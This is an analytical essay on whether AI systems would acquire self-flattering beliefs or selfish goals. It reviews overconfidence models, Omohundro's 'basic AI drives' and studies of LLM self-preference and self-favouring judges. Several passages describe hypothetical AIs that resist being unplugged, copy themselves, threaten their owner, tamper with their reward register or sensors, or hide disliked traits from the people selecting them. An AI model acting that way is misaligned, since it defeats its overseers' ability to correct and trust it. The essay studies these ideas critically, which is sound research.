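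The theory also fits several older findings that Moore and Healy collect. People rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. New drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better. Driving feels easy to people who do it every day, and this may explain much of what the surveys of drivers found.

The overconfidence of Schwardmann and van der Weele's control group therefore seems weaker as evidence of bias. Sound reasoners could also overrate their chances on a single test that felt easier than they expected, since each would attribute part of that ease to their own ability. This objection doesn't apply to the extra confidence of the participants who expected an interview, because both groups took the same test.

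Overprecision is harder to explain away. Moore and Healy worked out the range of scores in which each student had placed about 90% of their confidence, and the real score fell inside it only 73% of the time. The ranges were too narrow at every level of difficulty, for both the students' own scores and other people's. Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to predict when this will happen. Overprecision is close to one of the beliefs on Yudkowsky's list, an inflated view of how correct one's political opinions are. The experiment therefore found a consistent bias in people's own favour in how far they trusted their judgement, but not in how highly they ranked their ability.

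Any mind that reasons from limited evidence could show the reversing pattern. More evidence about others would remove it, but better reasoning would not, because 74 and 62 are already the best estimates the evidence allows. A machine with access to everyone's results would have no reason to misjudge how it compares with them.

The direction of the error is less certain for a language model than for a student. The model has learned from a great deal of text about how people perform in examinations, most of it written before the model existed, so it may know more about people than about itself. If the two weights were swapped, the model would estimate its own score on the easy test at 62 and other people's at 74, and would place itself too low.

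Researchers looking for vanity in a model should therefore also test it on hard tasks. A model that ranks itself above others on easy tasks may only be estimating sensibly from what it knows. But this theory predicts that anyone who knows themselves better than they know others will be modest about hard tasks, so if the model ranks itself above others on those too, vanity becomes a more likely explanation.

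### Claims on a contested prize

Competition can favour overconfidence even when nobody can tell what anybody else believes. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who come across a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets r and loses nothing. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the more capable one takes the resource. If neither claims it, both get nothing.

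Each individual sees the other's capability with an error, which in the simpler version of the model is equally likely to be ε too high or ε too low. Each also sees its own capability with a fixed bias k, which is positive in overconfident individuals, zero in accurate ones and negative in underconfident ones. Writing θ for real capability and ν for the error in viewing the rival, individual i claims the resource if

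θᵢ + kᵢ > θⱼ + νᵢ

An individual makes a claim if it believes it would win a fight. Types that earn higher payoffs become more common, either because they reproduce more or because others copy them.

Suppose two rivals each misjudge the other's capability by 10 points, either up or down, and each overestimate their own by 10. A claimant with a real capability of 50 faces a rival that appears to have 55. The claimant compares 60 with 55 and claims, though it would have walked away if it had rated itself accurately at 50. The rival's real capability is either 45 or 65, and it sees the claimant's as either 40 or 60. Johnson and Fowler treat the four combinations as equally likely.

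| Rival's real capability | Rival's view of itself | Rival's view of the claimant | What happens | Claimant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 75 | 40 | They fight and the claimant loses | −c |
| 65 | 75 | 60 | They fight and the claimant loses | −c |
| 45 | 55 | 40 | They fight and the claimant wins | r − c |
| 45 | 55 | 60 | The rival gives way | r |

The average is r/2 − 3c/4, which is positive when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. With a prize of 20 and a cost of 10, the overconfident claimant gains 2.5 on average, while the accurate one gets nothing by leaving. With a prize of 10, the overconfident claimant loses 2.5. (The supplement to the paper gives r/4 − 3c/4 for this encounter because it counts all three fights as defeats. The corrected figure agrees with the threshold that Johnson and Fowler derive in their main analysis.)

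When r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population in the simpler version is one in which everyone is overconfident by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an accurate population is also possible if the errors in judging rivals are small enough. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident individuals is stable.

Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the errors follow a bell curve. Overconfidence evolves when r/c is above about 0.7, underconfidence evolves when it is below that, and accuracy is stable only exactly at the threshold. The threshold falls to about 0.45 if winning a fight costs only a fifth as much as losing one. In either direction, the bias that evolves is larger when rivals are harder to judge.

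Nobody in this model bluffs. A rival reacts to how capable the claimant looks and cannot tell how capable it feels, so lying about one's strength would have no effect, and there is no lie for a facial expression to give away. The model keeps only one of Yudkowsky's three conditions, competition. The overconfident claimant benefits because some stronger rivals are too cautious to make a claim, and because it stays in contests that it would win but that a claimant that judged its strength accurately would leave.

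It is uncertain whether human ancestors lived under conditions that favoured overconfidence. *Overconfidence is universal?* (2018) points out that the model produces underconfidence as readily as overconfidence, and that Johnson and Fowler could only speculate that prizes were large enough through human history. The study also found that overconfidence in four populations differed systematically between subjects, incentives and levels of knowledge, which a single fixed bias would not predict. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated wars between states and found that overconfident states came to predominate. This supports the model's logic in a more complicated setting, but only in simulation.

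### Bold decisions from accurate beliefs

The model lets only self-assessment vary, so its individuals can become bolder only by overestimating themselves. They claim a resource when they think they are stronger, whatever the prize is worth and whatever a fight would cost. An individual with an accurate view of itself could instead claim unless the rival looks at least 10 points stronger. In the encounter above, it would compare 50 with 55 − 10, while the overconfident individual compares 50 + 10 with 55. The two would always make the same decisions and earn the same payoffs, so selection on payoffs alone could not favour either. Overconfidence in the model therefore substitutes for a better rule, and Pinker's objection to the miscalibrated thermometer applies here too.

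Soon after the model appeared, the biologists Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) raised a related complaint in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*. They argue that explanations based on the benefits of overestimating one's chances in a conflict are incomplete, and they want researchers to distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. The overconfident claimant in the contest for a prize of 20 makes a good decision based on a distorted belief. A theory can explain that decision without explaining why the belief is distorted.

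Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues largely accept this point in *The evolution of error* (2013), although Johnson was one of the two people who built the original model. They work with error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, a decision-maker does well to lean towards the less harmful one. Mistaking a stick for a snake does little harm, but the reverse can be fatal. They grant, however, that a person who knew the probabilities and the harm each mistake would do could manage these errors by acting cautiously on accurate beliefs.

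They therefore look to the limits of brains and evolution to explain biased beliefs. People often lack the figures for such a calculation and would find it taxing even with them. A biased belief may also have required fewer resources, allowed quicker action, or been easier to build from existing mental machinery. Natural selection moves by small improvements, so it can get stuck with a biased belief if every path to a better design leads through worse ones. Johnson and Fowler make a similar argument for their own rule, which gives the same results as a much more demanding calculation of expected payoffs.

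These reasons are plausible, but they apply to shortcuts in general, and a threshold that favours bold action is as simple a shortcut as an inflated opinion of oneself. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues extend error management to machines with the example of the smoke alarm, which manufacturers set to go off too easily because a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm. The example fits the objection at least as well as the theory, because a smoke alarm needs only a low threshold for sounding, not an overestimate of the chance of a fire.

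A fixed bias also does badly when the stakes vary. Suppose the claimant faces the same overconfident rival many times, with a prize of 20 in half of the encounters and 10 in the rest, and fighting always takes 10 off the claimant's payoff. An overconfident claimant gains 2.5 on average when the prize is 20 and loses 2.5 when it is 10, so it averages zero overall. A claimant that judges itself accurately and works out the expected payoff claims only the larger prize and averages 1.25.

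A designer can write that second rule directly, even if natural selection could never have produced it, and a machine that follows it gains nothing from overconfidence. To recreate the model's conditions, the machine's builders would have to let many versions compete for prizes, copy the most successful ones, and leave them no way to become bolder except by overestimating their own abilities.

Trained machines are harder to predict than machines whose makers write their rules. If training rewards only the results of contests, an inflated self-estimate and a bolder threshold can earn the same score, so training favours neither. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking the machine who would win and rewarding a correct answer, with no prize to claim. In the encounter above, an overconfident machine would predict its own victory, while one with a bolder threshold would predict the rival's,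 even though it would still claim the prize if it had the chance.

Learning among competitors can distort their values as well as their beliefs. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (2021) models a group whose members repeatedly choose between a selfish action and one that benefits the group. When they learn from their real payoffs, the group settles into a state in which some members act selfishly and do better than the rest. Selection then favours individuals biased towards the selfish action, and after enough selection the rewards they experience can differ considerably from the real payoffs. These individuals overvalue taking more than their share, but they may judge their own abilities accurately.

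## Whether self-centred goals would distort beliefs

Selfishness and self-flattery often go together in people, so it is natural to expect a machine with self-centred goals to have self-centred beliefs too. For that to happen, machines would first have to acquire such goals, and the goals would then have to distort their beliefs.

### Goals without an "I"

Yudkowsky argues that evolution added selfishness to minds. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so human instincts and emotions all developed around the individual who has them. He describes human goals as sharing one structure that contains the variable "I", for which each person substitutes their own name. A machine's goals need not contain that variable. He expects that a young AI of the kind he planned would respond to a question about its own welfare with "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question but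 find it no more persuasive.

Such an AI would still know a lot about itself, because it would need a detailed model of its parts to improve them. It would also have reasons to look after them. Yudkowsky points out that his computer is useful for many of his goals, but its welfare is not one of those goals. In another example, an AI that breaks a toe while crossing a room keeps its weight off the toe, because a worse fracture would make it harder to cross other rooms, which it needs to do for some further purpose.

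Perhaps any system that can represent itself would end up valuing itself. Yudkowsky replies that if self-reference had this effect, a goal system would value the goal system, whereas humans value the whole person, which is what reproduces. This fits an evolutionary origin for human selfishness well, but a machine might become selfish in some other way.

An AI might also come to value a useful habit for its own sake. Yudkowsky discusses this for retaliation but means his argument to apply generally. An AI that protected itself in order to control traffic could make self-protection an unconditional instinct and save a step of reasoning, which he thinks would make it perhaps 0.01% or 1% faster. But it would then protect itself even when this made the traffic worse, so its present goals would give it reason not to make the change. The argument works for an AI that chooses its own modifications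 with foresight, but training by score involves no such foresight. If self-protection helped with the task in every training situation, the conditional and unconditional versions would score almost the same.

### Survival as a means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro is more worried about how machines with harmless goals would behave. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it would resist being unplugged. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. *Rational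 Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls staying plugged in an "instrumental subgoal". If the robot expected its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it would aim to stop the owner permanently, and its chess goal would give it no reason to avoid murder.

The chess robot values its survival only as a means to play chess, even though protecting itself looks selfish. Suppose its goal is for machines to win as many games as possible. It expects to win 1,000 more games, but a better robot built from its parts would win 3,000. It should then accept being scrapped. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the LessWrong Wiki, a community encyclopaedia, mentions a more extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals decides to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over.

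Whether the robot resists replacement depends largely on how its designers word its goal. If the goal is for the robot itself to win as many games as possible, its successor's 3,000 wins don't count towards it, and the robot should resist. Omohundro's robot probably has this kind of goal, since it keeps a count of the games it has won. Ordinary record-keeping can therefore make a machine's goals refer to itself without any evolution. Survival would still be only a means, because the robot would have no reason to keep running once there were no more games to win. Until then, it would resist being unplugged much as a robot that valued survival for its own sake would.

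### From goals to beliefs

Suppose a machine does value its own survival as an end. Its memory has a 20% chance of failing in the next month. If the memory failed, the machine would lose 50 units of whatever it values, and making a backup would use up 5. Without a backup, its expected loss is 10, so it should make one. A vain machine that put the chance of failure at 5% would expect to lose only 2.5, so it would skip the backup. It would then lose 10 on average, 5 more than if it had made the backup. If it valued its memory at 80 units, the same mistake would leave it 11 units worse off on average.

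Whatever its goal, an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value does at least as well on average with accurate probabilities as with any others, because different probabilities can only lead it to a different action. A selfish agent therefore has as much reason as any other to see itself accurately. Errors that don't change a decision can survive, however. A machine that mistakenly put the chance of failure at 12% would lose nothing, because it would still make the backup unless its estimate fell below 10%.

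Omohundro reaches a similar view from the same reasoning that predicts resistance to being unplugged. He expects nearly every such system to model itself very carefully, because a badly judged change to its own workings could spoil its whole future. He also expects it to remove its own irrationalities, including ones that no competitor is yet exploiting. A machine with these drives might still have a much fuller record of itself than of others, and so overclaim credit as the partners in Ross and Sicoly's study did, but it would have a reason to correct the error.

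All this assumes that a belief affects the agent only through its own choices. Yudkowsky's candidate for chief is an exception, because his listeners also respond to what he believes. So is an agent that is rewarded directly for holding a belief. Suppose the machine with the unreliable memory received 6 units for believing that the chance of failure was 5%. It would lose 5 by skipping the backup but still come out 1 ahead. A self-flattering belief benefits an agent whenever the reward for holding it is greater than the loss from the worse decisions it causes.

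### Valuing the indicator

A designer could create such a reward by accident. In Omohundro's talk, the chess robot has a memory register that stores the number of games it has won. If its goal is to make this number as large as possible, it does better by adding to the register directly than by playing chess. He compares this to rats that had wires in their pleasure centres and kept pressing a button instead of eating. To prevent this, he proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world.

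The false number is also a false belief only if the robot uses the register to judge how well it plays chess. Suppose the robot has won 8 of its 20 games and then enters 980 wins in games it never played, so that the register shows 988 wins in 1,000 games. If it also keeps a separate, accurate record, it can still know that it wins 40% of the time. If the altered record is the only one, the robot will put its chance of winning the next game at nearly 99%, an observer-biased belief that it formed without ever having to impress anyone. It will then accept a match in which the loser gives the winner 10 hours of computing time, though it should expect to lose 2 hours on average.

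Even so, the distortion could stay narrow. The register needs electricity, so the robot has good reason to have accurate beliefs about its power supply and about anyone who might reset the number. The false belief could also be about something other than the robot. For example, a cleaning robot that valued a low reading from its dirt sensor might cover the sensor and conclude that the floor was clean.

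Yudkowsky rejects the idea that every mind must come to value its indicators of success rather than success itself. He argues that if an indicator always replaced success, an indicator of that indicator should replace it in turn, with no clear stopping point. A mind that began by enlarging a counter would end up valuing its belief that the counter was large. This is a good objection to the claim that all goal systems must fail this way, but it doesn't rule out a badly written goal settling on one particular register. If a mind did come to value its belief about the counter, it would be directly rewarded for falsely believing that the counter was large.

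Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may often avoid faking their reward signals, either because they don't know how or because, as Yudkowsky also argued, they judge the result by their present goals. He calls the argument speculative and accepts that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong. The second reason does not apply to an agent whose present goal is the reward signal itself.

### Natural selection or domestication

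Competition between AI systems might produce selfish goals that no designer intended. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues this from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three, because customers want different systems for different purposes, developers build new versions from old ones, and companies imitate successful products.

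Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Companies with less successful agents then copy it. He expects such competition to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves. He thinks many generations of agents could pass within minutes.

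He defines selfishness by behaviour, however, not intention. An AI is selfish in his sense if it tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others. One that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job often qualifies. An AI could therefore be very selfish without valuing its own welfare or having any opinion of itself. He comes closest to discussing beliefs when he notes that a product may spread because it only appears useful. Users who cannot check an AI's work might well prefer one that sounds confident.

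In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's prediction. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, but it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because people kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. An instinct for self-preservation almost always helps a wild animal leave descendants, but whether it helps a domesticated one depends on what the breeders want.

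Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They argue that AI has been domesticated so far, since people decide which systems to develop and release. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, did not produce its successor by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a Darwinian contest between them would be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because people have bred some dogs to fight and an army might select the most lethal AI.

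Commercial competition could still produce systems that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers understand so little of how it works internally. But they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing about genes, and their breeding was still not blind selection. The farmers' ignorance did cause accidents, such as poisonous potato varieties.

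Domestication seems the better comparison as long as people choose which systems survive, but breeders can select only for traits they can observe. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. But Omohundro's chess robot would have reason to hide its plans purely for the sake of chess, without being selfish. Boudry and Friederich set Omohundro's argument aside as outside the scope of their paper. They are right that such deception would not be natural selection, but it would weaken the control their comparison depends on.

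### Reasoning models in economic games

*AI Is Learning to Be Selfish, Study Warns* (SciTechDaily, 2025), a university press text, describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment as evidence that more advanced AI systems behave more selfishly. The experiment, reported in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Li and Shirado tested one pair of models from each of four developers and ran 100 trials of each game with each model.

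In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each either keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. Each ends up with 200 if both give and 100 if both keep, but a player is 100 points better off keeping, whatever the other does. In the public goods game, four players each either keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. Each contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, though each player would have 200 if everyone contributed.

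| Model | Average gift in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100% | 99% |
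| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32.1 | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model gave less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without it. Paired models may also differ in ways other than reasoning, a problem that a test using only GPT-4o avoids. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning before deciding, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7%. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

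Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. These appear to be group totals that exclude the points players were given, and the maximum for such a total is 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's cooperation declined. SciTechDaily quotes Li as saying that the reasoning models dragged down the cooperative ones by 81%. That figure matches the gap between the all-GPT-4o and all-o1 groups, but the all-o1 groups included no cooperative models for o1 to influence.

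The prompts stated the payoffs but never told the models to maximise their own points, so the models that kept their points may have supplied this aim themselves. In one trial, the last of GPT-4o's five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. This could indicate a selfish goal, but textbooks on such games usually assume that each player wants points, and a model that works through the payoffs may assume the same, even though it has no use for the points afterwards.

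The choices also fit poorly with a stable selfish goal. A player who cared only about its own points would give nothing in the dictator game, yet o1 gave away 42 points on average. DeepSeek-V3 shared almost equally in that game but cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas. In another game, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else. A purely selfish player would never do this, but o1 did in 59% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 did in all of them.

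Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning methods may be competitive because they derive from earlier work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but they don't test this. They also cite studies in which language models proposed cooperative options once the prompt specified social preferences. This suggests that the models work out how to meet whatever aims the prompt gives them. An experimenter could check this by telling the same model to play for its own points, the group's total or a stranger's points. If the model is only calculating, its choices should change with the instruction. If it has a selfish goal, it should keep favouring itself even when told to play for the stranger, at least when it doesn't expect anyone to notice.

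## Self-preference in language models

A language model can favour itself even when it gains nothing. Researchers also count favouritism towards the model's name, its maker or its own output as self-preference. They mostly measure it by having a model pair names with pleasant and unpleasant words, or grade answers that include its own.

### Pairing names with words

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Some of its reasons for expecting no self-preference resemble Yudkowsky's. One is that language models have never faced the competitive selection that shaped people.

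In the main task, the prompt lists 16 words, half of them pleasant ("wonderful", "peace") and half unpleasant ("agony", "war"), and instructs the model to write one of two names after each. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses between the names GPT and Gemini, pairing "wonderful" with GPT counts as self-preference, and so does pairing "agony" with Gemini. A score of 50% means no preference.

On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98.4% of items and over Claude's in 90.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.7% against GPT and 86.7% against Claude. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.0% against GPT and 93.4% against Gemini. These figures leave out some replies that evaded the task, mainly ones in which Claude avoided attaching bad words to a competitor by giving itself every word. Including them lowers Claude's scores to 92.7% against GPT and 86.2% against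 Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues then repeated the GPT-4o test through the programming interface, and the preference disappeared. The scores were 52.7% against Gemini and 51.3% against Claude, neither distinguishable from chance. They traced the difference to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. On the website, this prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, but developers who use the programming interface have to write their own. Without one, GPT-4o was easily led to misidentify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0.

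The reported effect size implies that in most conversations GPT-4o gave nearly all the good words to one name and nearly all the bad words to the other. The average was still close to even, at 52.7%, because the favoured name was GPT in 125 conversations and Gemini in 114, with one tie. When a model sorts words this way, a slight bias can decide which name gets the good ones. A score of 98% therefore shows that the bias is reliable, but it may still be small.

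### Changing the name in the prompt

Lehr and colleagues used the confusion about identity to design an experiment. They added one line to the system prompt, giving the model either its true name or a rival's, and ran the word-pairing task 240 times in each condition. They later repeated the test with an invented model, Kingo, as the rival, and with four models whose weights are public.

| Model tested | Preference measured | Prompt gives true name | Prompt gives rival's name |
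|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama over Qwen | 64.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | Qwen over Llama | 99.1% | 31.8% |
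| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek over Mistral | 95.8% | 60.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral over DeepSeek | 91.3% | 39.3% |

GPT-4o again strongly favoured GPT when the prompt used its true name, but gave Gemini the favourable pairing in 99.8% of items when the prompt used Gemini's name instead. The preference weakened in every model that received a rival's name, and reversed in most of them.

Gemini's result against GPT is an exception, because its preference for its own name fell only to about even. In a second version of the task, the models paired names with words such as "I" and "mine" or "they" and "them". Even when the prompt called it ChatGPT, Gemini linked its own name with the first-person words in 44.4% of items, compared with 4.3% when the prompt called it Claude. Gemini seems to have only partly adopted the ChatGPT identity, which may explain why its preference did not shift further.

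The Kingo result is the most informative because Kingo doesn't exist, so the models couldn't have learned to favour it from training text. Both favoured it once the prompt said that they were Kingo. They also favoured its fictitious maker, Ramp AI, over their real makers.

Lehr and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because these models were easy to confuse about their identity. Four reasoning models gave the correct family name in 314 of 320 replies through the API, even though most of the questions presupposed a particular family. Newer models may therefore be harder to confuse, and it is uncertain whether a line in the prompt would shift their preferences as much.

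### Priming and role-play

One possible explanation is priming, in which the model favours whatever name it has just read. Lehr and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT". If reading the name were enough, the model should favour GPT about as strongly after these prompts as it did after "You are ChatGPT".

They never came close to doing so, but the pattern was mixed. With one wording, GPT-4o favoured GPT in 41.8% of items after reading that it was not ChatGPT, and in 77.1% after reading that it was not Gemini, which is consistent with an effect of identity. With another wording, the figures were 50.4% and 37.8%, which is consistent with priming. Across three wordings and two models, four of the six comparisons pointed towards identity, three of them clearly, and two pointed towards priming. Lehr and colleagues call the results decisive support for their account.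 The negative prompts alone do not justify so strong a claim, although priming does appear too weak to explain the main result.

Role-play is harder to rule out. A model whose prompt says "You are ChatGPT" might favour GPT because it is playing the part of ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a role should become neutral if also told to be neutral and unbiased. GPT-4o's preference for GPT fell only from 94.3% to 83.5%, though it refused the task in 65 of 480 attempts, and Gemini's preference hardly changed.

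This test does not separate the explanations well. The model must still give a name for every word and may not answer randomly, so it can follow the instruction to be neutral only by splitting the words evenly or refusing. A model may also be bad at acting neutral while it acts as ChatGPT. The results show that a simple instruction does not remove the preference, which matters in practice, but they don't establish that the preference is more than part of a role the model is playing.

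Lehr and colleagues also replaced the names with pronouns such as "me" and "not me". Both models strongly favoured "me" even without a system prompt, which the researchers take as evidence of a basic link between the self and goodness. But "me" appeared in a message from the user, so it did not have to refer to the model. A model that had learned only how people use the word might have answered the same way.

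### Judgements about people and products

Word pairings have no correct answers, so Lehr and colleagues also asked the models for advice on realistic decisions. They posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager, a software executive considering a security product, and a hospital representative considering a medical chatbot. The job candidate praised one model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one model instead of its competitor. The models answered on seven-point scales.

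| What GPT-4o rated | Prompt says ChatGPT: GPT version | Prompt says ChatGPT: Gemini version | Prompt says Gemini: GPT version | Prompt says Gemini: Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

In each row, the version that matches the name in the prompt gets the higher rating. Across both models and all rivals, this preference was statistically significant in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash under its true name. In one of them, it rated a chatbot that ran on Claude safer than one that ran on Gemini. The differences are usually less than a quarter of a point, but the models' ratings varied little, so a randomly chosen rating of the matching version would be higher than one of the other version about 65.6% of the time.

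The hiring result could partly reflect sensible reasoning. An executive who consults ChatGPT about a candidate probably works at a company that uses ChatGPT, and a candidate who dismisses it may fit in less well there. This explanation doesn't work for the medical chatbot, because a Gemini-powered chatbot is equally safe whatever the adviser is called. GPT-4o rated the chatbot half a point higher when GPT-4o itself was called Gemini than when it was called ChatGPT, so at least one of those ratings must be wrong.

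Reputation also influenced the answers. Even under the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's Sam Altman, whom it favoured in only 38.0% of items. Under the name Gemini, it favoured Altman in 9.0%, so the assigned identity changed the strength of this preference but not its direction.

### Models that grade their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. If these judges favour their own answers, they can distort rankings and any training that relies on their scores. But a judge may also rank its own answers first because they are the best.

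*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates favouritism from quality by comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three other strong models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers, although the two judges' figures alone would have suggested mild favouritism. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human graders on 74 of 100 answers checked.

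By this measure, small models show far more self-preference than large ones. The smallest Qwen model overestimated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, and a version with 28 times as many weights by only 2.1. However, a judge that chose winners at random could also score high on this measure. It would give its own answers a win rate of about 50%, and if they deserved 8.3%, it would overestimate their win rate by about 41.7 points without favouring them.

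Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) built a control for this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its opponent's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also failed against the same opponent, and repeated the measurement. A judge that was only confused should vote for both failed answers at the same rate, so a higher rate for its own would suggest that it favours itself.

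| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own failed answer | Excess over other models' failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
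| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random. Averaged across all experiments, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference tended to be larger for bigger models. This reverses the impression from *Beyond the Surface*, because bigger models make fewer mistakes as judges but seem to favour themselves more when they do make them.

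If a judge also prefers answers from closely related models, and some of the substitute answers came from them, the control would remove some real favouritism when it subtracts the votes for those answers. Even so, a tenth of the original effect is probably a better starting estimate than the full effect.

### Recognised authorship or familiar text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggest that a model may prefer a text because it recognises the text as its own, an influential explanation for the favouritism. All three models they tested could distinguish their own text from other text more than half the time. When they trained models to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion.

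The evidence has since weakened. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that studies of this kind often used the same group of models as both judges and competitors, so each judge's own answers were compared with those of a different set of models. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries less than they favoured other models' inferior summaries. Those tests were small, with 59 to 173 cases each, and relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior. Lehr and colleagues object more generally that a model may rate a certain style as good and therefore both write in it and reward it. The model would then prefer its own texts for their style rather than because it wrote them.

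The effect of style supports this objection. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite all the answers in one style, the small Llama model overrated itself by 7.2 points, down from 18.7. Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both, presumably because it made each model's answers more familiar to the other.

Language models also favour answers from other models in their family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how eight models and outside judges ranked the same medical answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and the bias towards answers from the same family was about as large. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. If the bias came from recognising authorship, this should have increased it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models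 that function similarly to them. A judge that favours familiar text would show these biases even without knowing which answer is its own.

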